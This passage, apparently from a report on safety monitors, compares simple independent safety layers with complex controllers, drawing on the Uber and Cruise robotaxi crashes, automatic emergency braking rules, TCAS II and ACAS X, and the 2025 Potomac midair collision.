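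They could instead have the lower monitor wait until the car ahead actually brakes hard. The supervisor could then allow the 20-metre gap, but if its judgement was wrong, the lower monitor would act too late to prevent a crash. With half a second to react and braking at 5 m/s², the self-driving car would hit the stationary car at 36 km/h. The braking would still be well worth having, because without the lower monitor the car would hit at 72 km/h.

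A simple monitor can therefore guarantee safety only if the supervisor never uses up the distance that the monitor needs. Within that limit, situation assessment can help by acting earlier. If the supervisor predicts that a car in the next lane is about to merge, it can slow down gently and open a 30-metre gap in advance, so the simple monitor does not need to brake. If the supervisor fails to predict the merge, the simple monitor stops the car abruptly, as it would have done without a supervisor. The supervisor can thus make the ride smoother without anyone having to verify its predictions, but engineers have to trust those predictions if they let the car drive closer than the worst case allows.

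## Two robotaxi accidents: emergency braking switched off, and a harmful recovery

In 2018 Uber's test cars had a complicated driving system with a simpler emergency brake beneath it, much like the combination described above. But the emergency brake switched off whenever the driving system was on, and one of these cars killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The accidents involve different failures, though both seem to teach that a car should simply stop. Only the first concerns a separate safety monitor.

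### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the first accident in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, which used a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was travelling at about 70 km/h on a lit road at night, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

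The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was a little over 100 metres away. Firm braking could have stopped it in about 30 metres. The driving system tracked her until the crash, but its classification of her changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
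| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system used an object's past positions and a typical goal for its class to predict its path. For a vehicle, the usual goal was to continue along its lane. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

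The woman was walking across the road from left to right, but the system never kept a usable record of her movement. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to watch for people doing that, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

A simpler tracker that stored positions and ignored classes would have recorded several seconds of the pedestrian's movement towards the car's lane. After the accident, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's class changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

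### The one-second delay

Uber's system had planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when steering around her was no longer possible.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³ (this rate of change in acceleration is called "jerk"). In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

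If the danger remained after the delay, Uber's system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even when braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

The alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked back at the road about a second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was still travelling at about 63 km/h.

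A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered less than it first appears. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately started braking within its own limits, it would have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h, because the jerk limit made the braking build up slowly. With the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h. Braking would also have given her slightly longer to get clear. The system had already taken 4.4 seconds to recognise the emergency after first detecting her, which was far longer than the delay.

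A crude monitor that braked fully for anything in the car's lane might just have stopped the car in time. The system first placed the pedestrian partly in that lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, when she was about 28 metres away. Police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so it needed 25 metres to stop, including 4 metres for a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. The same monitor would also have braked for a plastic bag, the kind of false alarm that worried Uber.

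With hard braking suppressed, the operator was the last barrier. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could run more cars.

### Why Volvo's emergency brake was off

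The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, Volvo's automatic emergency braking system. The system brakes when a collision is close and the driver doesn't react. This version could detect pedestrians and cyclists.

Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for disabling City Safety while Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars worked on the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize between braking commands from the two systems. The false alarms that led to the one-second delay came from Uber's own system, and the companies did not cite excessive braking by Volvo's system as a reason for disabling it.

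Because of the first problem, Volvo's system was not fully independent even though it had its own radar, and leaving it on could have made Uber's system less reliable.

The second problem arises whenever a monitor and a controller share brakes. One possible solution is to apply the harder of the two braking commands, so that neither system can cancel the other's emergency stop. That rule is easy to verify, but the car would then brake for both systems' false alarms.

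Uber solved both problems after the accident. It moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between City Safety and its own system, depending on the circumstances. Such a rule is more difficult to check than one that always follows the harder braking command, because engineers must show that it never lets the controller override the monitor at the wrong moment. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the accident, it kept City Safety on.

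Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 40 km/h, so this is only weak evidence about false alarms in faster traffic.

### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo simulated the accident with 20 variations in the woman's speed and direction. In the simulation, City Safety identified her as a danger from 50 metres away. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

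These results are probably optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the woman always walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety could also respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 69 km/h, and the car was moving at about 70 km/h when the simulated braking began.

Physical tests partly support this. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the accident on a closed course, using the same model of car at the same speed and a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult pedestrian at speeds up to 60 km/h, somewhat slower than the Uber car was travelling.

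The NTSB concluded more cautiously that switching City Safety off without replacing all its capabilities "removed a layer of safety redundancy". That conclusion holds even if Volvo's simulation was too favourable, because even late braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

City Safety had to recognise a pedestrian and judge whether she was on a collision course, which takes more than a distance threshold. It was still simpler than Uber's driving system and needed to recognise much less, because it did not have to plan a route or choose among many manoeuvres. The accident is therefore good evidence for keeping an independent emergency brake, but weaker evidence that such a brake should avoid situation assessment.

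### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the second accident, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. The firm mainly examined what Cruise had told officials. The technical findings come from an annex by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Both firms were working for Cruise, and Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients also included General Motors. However, Exponent's account of the car's mistakes was unflattering to Cruise, so there is little reason to think Exponent exaggerated them.

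A human-driven Nissan hit a woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, from IoT M2M Council, reports that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the Nissan hit her. The Cruise car slowed slightly just before it hit her too. Fox Business's *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the car could not have predicted the accident.

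One of the car's wheels ran over her and the car stopped. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car could have stayed where it was. Instead, it tried to pull over to the outermost lane and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). It reached about 7 mph (11 km/h) while doing so, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which later suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. She was seriously injured but survived.

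The car's software had to choose between an emergency stop and pulling over. Exponent traced the wrong choice to three errors:

- The car did not know where the woman was. Her legs were visible and the system detected them briefly, but it did not classify or track her.
- It inferred that something had hit its side, although the front of the car had hit her.
- It misjudged its own position and did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

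Pulling over can be sensible after a light knock to the side, when a car still works and would otherwise block traffic. Here, pulling over would achieve almost nothing because the car was already beside the kerb. Correcting any one of the three errors might have kept the car still.

The first two of the three errors shared a cause, since a person underneath the car was both hard to track and hard to match to a familiar type of collision. All three were therefore more likely to coincide than a designer might expect of separate errors.

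According to the report described in IoT World Today's *Cruise Under DOJ Investigation Following Published Report on Self-Driving Taxi Accident*, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A driver could have decided this without knowing what the car had hit. The Cruise car had to identify the type of collision before choosing its response, and it acted on the wrong type.

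The driving system itself initiated this manoeuvre, not an independent monitor, so the accident doesn't show that monitors with situation assessment are more dangerous than threshold monitors. But any component, including such a monitor, can go wrong in this way if it chooses between recoveries by inferring what has just happened. The risk-based supervisors in the previous section would have to make similar inferences.

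A simple independent device could have prevented the dragging by holding the brakes on after any detected impact until someone had checked the scene, in person or through cameras. It would need to detect an impact, but not where on the car it happened or what the car had collided with. It would also leave the car blocking its lane after every minor bump, which would matter more on some roads than on others.

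### When the stopped car is the hazard

The pedestrian in Tempe might have survived if the car had braked, and the woman in San Francisco would not have been dragged if the car had stayed still. But both accidents happened because a car failed to stop or stay stopped, so they are not evidence of how often stopping causes harm.

Trucks provide some evidence of that. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, describes a federal investigation, begun in May 2023 and still open, into certain Freightliner trucks. Drivers made 18 complaints that automatic emergency braking had activated with no obstacle on the road. In some cases the truck stopped completely in its lane. A driver following closely has no reason to expect that, and a loaded truck behind needs a long distance to stop. Other truckers have reported that the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a curve triggered braking.

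These are complaints rather than measurements, and nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from them without knowing how many trucks there were and how far they drove.

Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The Uber cars might have braked unexpectedly, but human drivers also run into the back of ordinary cars. The NTSB doesn't give the causes, so these collisions don't confirm Uber's concern about needless braking.

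Where a car stops also matters. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in a tunnel close to a fire should move off again if it can. After a collision, however, moving could injure someone under the car.

Some invented figures illustrate the choice between staying in the lane and pulling over after a light collision. Suppose a car stopped in a city lane has another serious collision once in 10,000 stops, and dragging a person does about as much harm as that second collision. If pulling over carries no other risk, it is better only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. On a motorway, where another vehicle might hit the stopped car once in 100 stops, pulling over is better as long as that chance is below 1 in 100.

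So the same level of doubt could justify moving the car on a motorway but leaving it where it is in a city. Engineers could fix a different response for each type of road, much as they can vary a distance threshold with speed, so this may not need a detailed model of the situation. They could also fit sensors beneath the car to detect a trapped person. But even a rule based on location depends on the car knowing where it is, and the Cruise car was wrong about its own lane.

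The risk of stopping also depends on how long the car stays stopped. A monitor could always stop the car after an impact and let a person decide whether to move it again. The car would be exposed to traffic while it waited, which may be tolerable on a quiet street but not in the fast lane of a motorway.

### Automatic emergency braking in late 2026

This kind of monitor has been used most extensively in ordinary cars with human drivers. Automatic emergency braking is now standard on almost all new light vehicles in the United States, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

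Studies of real crashes suggest that these systems prevent many crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, found that collision warning combined with automatic braking roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle ahead. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter, but the Institute found no such reduction on unlit roads at night.

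A federal standard of May 2024 would require better performance from light vehicles, including a warning system and automatic braking for both vehicles and pedestrians. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* gives the speed range for vehicles ahead as 6.2 to 90 mph (10 to 145 km/h) and the upper limit for pedestrians as 45.3 mph (73 km/h). Cars must avoid any collision in a set of standard tests. In November 2024, NHTSA clarified the warning requirements and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

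*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how the standard then faced litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and giving smaller manufacturers until September 2032. The extension is still a proposal, although some headlines, including the agency's own, present it as settled. The public has 60 days to comment once the Federal Register publishes it.

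NHTSA's administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also worries that manufacturers might be unable to certify their cars as compliant, and therefore unable to sell them.

The test results are another reason to be cautious about Volvo's simulation of the Tempe accident. The simulation assumed ideal sensors for a 2017 car driving at 70 km/h at night, which is optimistic if 2025 cars still have trouble at high speed or in poor light.

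*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which opposes the delay as "unnecessary" and finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles that rely on automatic braking. The objection has some force, although existing systems would remain in use. The delay would postpone stricter minimum performance requirements, especially in the conditions where current systems are weakest.

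Needless braking is still an open question in the rulemaking, and NHTSA has asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. A stricter standard could increase both if manufacturers meet it by making their systems brake earlier or on weaker evidence. Better sensors could improve detection without causing more false alarms, but would make every car more expensive.

The proposal also includes procedures for checking that the braking system can detect its own malfunctions and warn the driver. Without a warning, a failed emergency brake can go unnoticed for years if the driver never needs it. In a driverless car, the controller or a remote operator would have to receive the warning and take the car out of service.

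The crash reductions measured for human drivers with automatic braking can't be applied directly to robotaxis, because robotaxis make different mistakes. Automatic braking helps people who look away from the road or react too late. Uber's software was tracking the pedestrian throughout but failed to predict her path.

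## Collision avoidance between aircraft: from TCAS II to ACAS X

Carmakers are still trying to build an emergency brake that acts in time and doesn't brake needlessly. Aviation has had the same problem for more than thirty years. Large airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which applies rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its planned successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculated in advance. Both systems tell the pilots how to manoeuvre, and the pilots must carry out the manoeuvre themselves.

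*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of protection. Planners keep aircraft apart by design, for instance by giving eastbound and westbound flights different altitudes. Air traffic controllers then separate aircraft that still come close. The collision avoidance system is the last barrier, most active in the final minute before a possible collision. The United States made it compulsory for large aircraft after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986.

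### How TCAS II chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS II detects nearby aircraft by sending radio queries to their transponders, devices that reply automatically with the aircraft's identity and altitude. It calculates the distance from the time the reply takes and estimates a rough direction from the signal. Because it doesn't use the controllers' radar, TCAS is independent of air traffic control, but it still depends on the other aircraft's transponder. If that transponder is off, TCAS cannot detect the aircraft, and if it reports the wrong altitude, it can mislead both TCAS and the controllers.

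The main measurement is the estimated time to closest approach. In its simplest form, this is the distance divided by the closing speed. Two aircraft 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots have 30 seconds left. Slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) give a limit of 20 to 48 seconds for the first warning, depending on the system's sensitivity setting. There is also a minimum distance of 0.3 to 1.3 nautical miles, because an aircraft that closes slowly can be far too near before it reaches the time limit. At 0.3 nautical miles and a closing speed of 18 knots, it is still a minute away. Similar limits apply to altitude.

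The first warning is a traffic advisory. A voice announces "Traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend, level off or keep the present vertical speed, but never to turn.

TCAS chooses the direction first and then the strength. Suppose the closest approach is 25 seconds away and the other aircraft will then be 100 feet higher. TCAS allows five seconds for the pilots to react. In the remaining 20 seconds, a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute covers 500 feet, ignoring the time needed to reach that rate. Descending would leave 600 feet between the aircraft and climbing would leave 400, so TCAS chooses to descend.

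TCAS then selects the weakest downward instruction that leaves enough vertical separation, say 400 feet. "Do not climb" would leave only 100 feet, and descending at 2,500 feet per minute would be more than necessary, so TCAS instructs the pilots to descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

If both aircraft carry TCAS, the one with the lower transponder address chooses its direction first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", so that they don't pick the same direction. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS reduced the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 (a coverage of about 88%) when one aircraft carried it, and by a factor of about 62 (about 98%) when both did and their pilots followed the advice.

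### What the rules get wrong

TCAS projects each aircraft's current movement in a straight line and has no information about planned maneuvers, so it can react to dangers that the pilots have already planned to avoid. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and will level off 1,000 feet below another. When the climbing aircraft is 1,500 feet below the other, its projected path reaches the other's altitude in 30 seconds.

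According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), aircraft in level flight still get resolution advisories for this reason, although engineers have changed the logic to reduce them. Pilots keeping apart by sight also trigger many advisories, because they can safely fly closer together than the thresholds allow. Katz and colleagues write that needless alerts have become more common as traffic has grown, especially around busy airports.

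TCAS advice can also fail to prevent a collision. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to climb, but they followed a controller's instruction to descend. The other crew also descended, as TCAS had told them to. Katz and colleagues count the system's fixed assumptions about behaviour as a factor in the accident.

Later monitoring in Europe found two weaknesses in version 7.0 of the software, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*. One was the logic for reversing an advisory when the aircraft don't move as expected. The other was the wording "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", an instruction to climb or descend more slowly. In many recorded cases, pilots climbed or descended faster instead. According to an FAA booklet, version 7.1 improved the reversal logic and replaced the wording with "Level off, level off".

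Such repairs are slow because TCAS consists of many if-then rules. Katz and colleagues explain that changing one rule can affect both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict, so even a small change needs extensive analysis. This complicates the usual argument for simple checks, because an engineer who can understand each TCAS rule still can't tell from reading them all how often the whole set will prevent a collision or interrupt a normal flight.

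### How ACAS X calculates its advice

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, list the uncertainties that make collision avoidance hard. Sensors are noisy, pilots respond differently, and aircraft don't all move in the same way. ACAS X represents these uncertainties as probabilities.

In the airliner version, five quantities describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the previous advisory. A model gives the probability of each situation that could follow a moment later. It assumes that the other aircraft changes its vertical speed at random, with small changes more likely than large ones. It also treats the pilots' delay as random, with a fixed chance each second that they begin to respond. If that chance is one in five, the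 average delay is five seconds, but about one crew in nine will not have responded after ten.

The designers give a cost to everything they want to avoid. A collision costs a great deal. An advisory costs a little, and so does strengthening or reversing one. The cost of an action a in a situation s is then

cost(s, a) = immediate cost of a + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × lowest cost in s′.

Here s′ is a possible next situation, P is its probability, and the sum covers every s′. The cost of a situation depends on the costs of later ones, so the computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards, a method called dynamic programming.

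### A small example: alert now or wait

Suppose the system can alert at 30 or at 20 seconds before closest approach. At 30 seconds the other aircraft's course is doubtful. Nine times in ten it will have turned away ten seconds later, and one time in ten it will still be converging. These figures are invented, and real encounters end in collision far less often:

- An alert at 30 seconds leaves one collision in 10,000 encounters.
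- An alert at 20 seconds, given only if the aircraft is still converging, leaves one collision in 500 of those cases.
- With no alert at all, one in five of the converging cases ends in a collision.

Suppose an alert carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 1,000. The calculation starts 20 seconds before a possible collision, with the aircraft still converging. An alert at that point leaves a 1 in 500 chance of collision, so its expected penalty is 1 + 1,000/500 = 3. Doing nothing leaves a 1 in 5 chance, for an expected penalty of 1,000/5 = 200, so the system should alert. The calculation then moves back to 30 seconds. An immediate alert leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision, for an expected penalty of 1 + 1,000/10,000 = 1.1. Waiting has only a 1 in 10 chance of leading to the situation at 20 seconds, so its expected penalty is 3/10 = 0.3, and the system should wait.

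If the penalty for a collision is 100,000 instead, the expected penalty is 20.1 for waiting and 11 for an immediate alert, so the system should alert at once. The two policies compare as follows over 100,000 encounters.

| Policy | Alerts | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at 30 seconds | 100,000 | 10 |
| Wait until 20 seconds | 10,000 | 20 |

The early alert prevents ten collisions but adds 90,000 alerts, so it is worthwhile only if preventing one collision matters more than avoiding 9,000 alerts. The thresholds in TCAS involve the same kind of trade-off, but nobody can read the ratio from them. The designers of ACAS X have to choose a number for it. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes tuning the system to be acceptable in operation as well as safe.

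Delaying an alert can be the best choice even when there is a real risk of collision. Katz and colleagues show that when two aircraft fly level at almost the same altitude, the calculated policy delays the alert until it is clearer which one will end up higher. The policy also gives no advisory when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending could prevent it.

### A simple device with a very large table

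All of this calculation happens on the ground. In flight, ACAS X estimates the present situation, finds the nearest entries in the table, interpolates between them and picks the action with the lowest cost.

Because its sensors are imperfect, ACAS X calculates a penalty for each action in several possible situations and weights the penalties by the probability of each situation. Suppose that descending has a penalty of 2 if the other aircraft will pass above and 40 if it will pass below, that climbing has the reverse, and that waiting has a penalty of 15 in both cases. If the other aircraft is 80% likely to pass above, descending has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6 and is the best choice. If that probability is only 60%, the expected penalty for descending is 17.2, so the system waits. With more than one aircraft nearby, ACAS X calculates the penalties for each aircraft separately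 and chooses the action with the smallest worst-case penalty.

ACAS X assesses the situation by predicting what may happen and estimating the risk, but its onboard decision logic only looks up numbers in a table and averages them. Engineers can check that small program thoroughly. Manufacturers also find it easier to install a table than to translate hundreds of rules into code, and they can update the logic by loading a new table. The tracking software that supplies the inputs for the lookup is more complex because it has to combine data from several sensors and estimate its own uncertainty.

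The table is very large. If engineers divided the altitude difference into 40 steps, each aircraft's vertical speed into 25 and the time into 40, and allowed for ten previous advisories, the table would cover ten million situations. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible advisories plus "clear of conflict", so each situation could need up to 17 entries. Every further quantity multiplies the total. The drone version also advises on turns, and its horizontal logic uses seven quantities, as *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) explains. Some researchers have compressed the tables with neural networks, which saves memory but brings back a component that is difficult to verify.

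Proving that the device reads its table correctly doesn't prove that the table gives good advice. The entries come from a model that divides continuous flight into a grid and assumes certain probabilities. Researchers have therefore compared the advice with equations of motion. The 2021 work treats an encounter as a game between the two aircraft and proves conditions under which one of them can avoid a collision whatever the other does. An earlier proof allowed the other aircraft less freedom. In some situations, the table in a development version of ACAS X gave advice outside the range that this proof had shown to be safe.

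Such a conflict isn't always an error. A table optimised for average outcomes will sometimes accept a small risk of collision to avoid many alerts, as in the example above, while a proof of safety has to cover the worst case. Engineers can still use the conflict to identify exactly which entries to examine. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) instead used machine learning to search simulated encounters for the most likely ways in which prototypes of ACAS X could fail.

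### Fewer alerts, but no aircraft using it

Most of the measured improvement is in the number of alerts. The NTSB cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa, the airliner version, improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65% compared with TCAS II. *Adaptive Stress Testing* also reports fewer reversals and fewer cases of aircraft crossing each other's altitude.

These are simulation results, so they depend on how realistic the simulated encounters are. Katz and colleagues describe encounter models built from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. That is a strong basis for simulating today's traffic, but it could become outdated, as happened to the assumptions behind TCAS and the coverage figure for Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car.

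The standard for ACAS Xa was ready in 2018, yet the NTSB found that no system was in operation. European regulators didn't recognise the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment that they couldn't certify in Europe. Airlines still don't have to switch. The FAA no longer certifies new TCAS designs, but manufacturers may keep producing the existing ones indefinitely.

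### The pilot has to act

TCAS and ACAS X depend on the pilots to fly the avoidance maneuver, whereas most of the monitors in the earlier cases apply the brakes or shut the machine down themselves. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter also flies the recovery itself. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes FAA guidance that a late or reluctant response from pilots could "significantly decrease or negate" the protection.

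Needless alerts therefore do more harm here than in a machine that brakes itself. Suppose a system would prevent 98% of collisions if pilots always obeyed it. If they ignore one advisory in ten because so many earlier ones were needless, it prevents only about 88%, and the share it fails to prevent rises from 2% to nearly 12%. Reducing alerts by 65% might also improve safety by making pilots more likely to comply, although a simulation in which every pilot complies would not show this.

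Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, found a related weakness in early designs, which assumed that pilots always respond in the same way. Advice calculated on that assumption can become less safe when a real pilot responds differently. Modeling the pilot's response probabilistically makes the advice less dependent on the pilot responding after one exact delay.

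According to slides from the NTSB (2026), pilots must obey a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, but they may not manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone.

### The collision near Reagan airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet was coming in to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following a published route along the river. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the eastern shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane.

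According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the NTSB's board put the main blame on this route and on the organisations that had failed to deal with known risks. The article also lists contributing factors, including a blocked radio message, the helicopter flying above the published altitude limit, and the limitations of both aircraft's collision avoidance systems.

Seventeen seconds before the collision, a controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at the same moment, and the crew did not hear the words "pass behind".

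When US Army helicopter PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342 collided, the helicopter had no TCAS, and the rules didn't require one. The jet's TCAS II issued a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision. It gave no resolution advisory because it blocks them below 900 feet during descent. Wagner (2026) states in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the system worked as designed. The crew heard "Traffic, traffic", with no indication of where to look, and the rules didn't allow them to manoeuvre on that warning alone.

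### Why the strongest alerts stop near the ground

TCAS stops telling pilots to descend at roughly 1,100 feet above the ground, because below that height the ground is also a danger. The designers switched off all resolution advisories near the ground because, in early versions, aircraft waiting to take off set off advisories in aircraft about to land, and the designers could not filter these out.

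Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, and this information could be used to reduce such alerts. But the NTSB found that nobody had ever adjusted the limits. The problem was in the specification, as it was with the roll-rate limit on Flight 903.

There are still good reasons to be careful about allowing resolution advisories at low altitude. Aircraft near an airport fly close together even in normal operations. The helicopter's transponder reported altitude in steps of 100 feet, but the route left only 75 feet between it and a landing jet. If the two had crossed there as planned, TCAS could not have reliably distinguished a safe crossing from a collision. Allowing resolution advisories would have led pilots to abandon some safe landings.

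The control tower has its own conflict alert, which illustrates the risk of too many alerts. The NTSB cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. The tower's alert activated five times in the 18 minutes before the accident. The controller dealt with another helicopter before responding to the final alert, about six seconds after it activated. The NTSB recommended alerts that show how serious each conflict is.

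### What ACAS X would have changed

Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT research centre that helped develop both systems, simulated the encounter with different equipment. It ran each version at least 100 times with varying sensor errors and counted how often the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and obeyed resolution advisories after five seconds.

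| Equipment | Lowest altitude for the jet's resolution advisories | Reduction in near-collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II in the jet, modified | 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa in the jet, modified | 300 feet | More than 90% |
| TCAS II in the jet, draft ACAS Xr in the helicopter | 900 feet (unchanged) | More than 50% |

ACAS Xa in its present form would not have given the jet's crew a resolution advisory either, because it has the same fixed altitude limits as TCAS II. These limits would have blocked the optimised table's strongest advice, so the table would have been of no use in this encounter. Wagner reports only that the traffic advisory would have come eight seconds earlier.

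Lowering the limit in TCAS II would have removed about two-thirds of the risk, so much of the benefit comes from that change alone. ACAS X's better logic cuts the remaining risk from roughly a third of the original to a tenth. The draft of ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, stops issuing advisories below 200 feet, and Lincoln Laboratory expected a significantly larger benefit if that limit were lowered to 100 feet.

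But these runs are all variations on one encounter that ended in a collision, so they don't measure how many safe landings the lower limit would interrupt. At a hypothetical rate of one needless climb per 10,000 landings, a country with ten million landings a year would have 1,000 a year, each sending an aircraft back into busy airspace. Regulators need the actual rate before they can choose a limit.

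### Changes since the accident

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately and removed the dangerous section of the helicopter route from its charts in March 2025. This was probably the most direct remedy, because it removed the hazard instead of relying on the last barrier.

In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to require ACAS X in new aircraft and in existing aircraft that must carry TCAS. It also wanted helicopters in the busiest airspace to carry ACAS Xr once that standard is published. It asked the FAA to evaluate whether the altitude limits could safely be lowered, and to require the change only if they could. It also wanted traffic advisories to announce where the other aircraft is.

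Congress has concentrated on ADS-B In, equipment that receives the GPS positions other aircraft broadcast and shows them to the pilots. The NTSB calculated that it would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than TCAS did, with the words "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending". ADS-B In doesn't recommend a manoeuvre, so the crew would still have had to find the helicopter or ask the controller about it.

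The helicopter carried a tablet that could have given a similar warning 48 seconds before the collision, but the crew's helmets weren't connected to it. Army pilots also told investigators that flying so low took too much attention for them to watch a tablet.

A bill to make ADS-B In compulsory passed the Senate unanimously in December 2025 but failed in the House by one vote after the Pentagon withdrew its support, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. On 17 November 2026, Senator Ted Cruz announced that the two chambers had reached an agreement in principle. Walsh (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that the provisions on military aircraft are still under negotiation. Those provisions matter because the Black Hawk wasn't broadcasting its position that night, and the 59-second warning the NTSB calculated relied on ground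 stations to relay that position.

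## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

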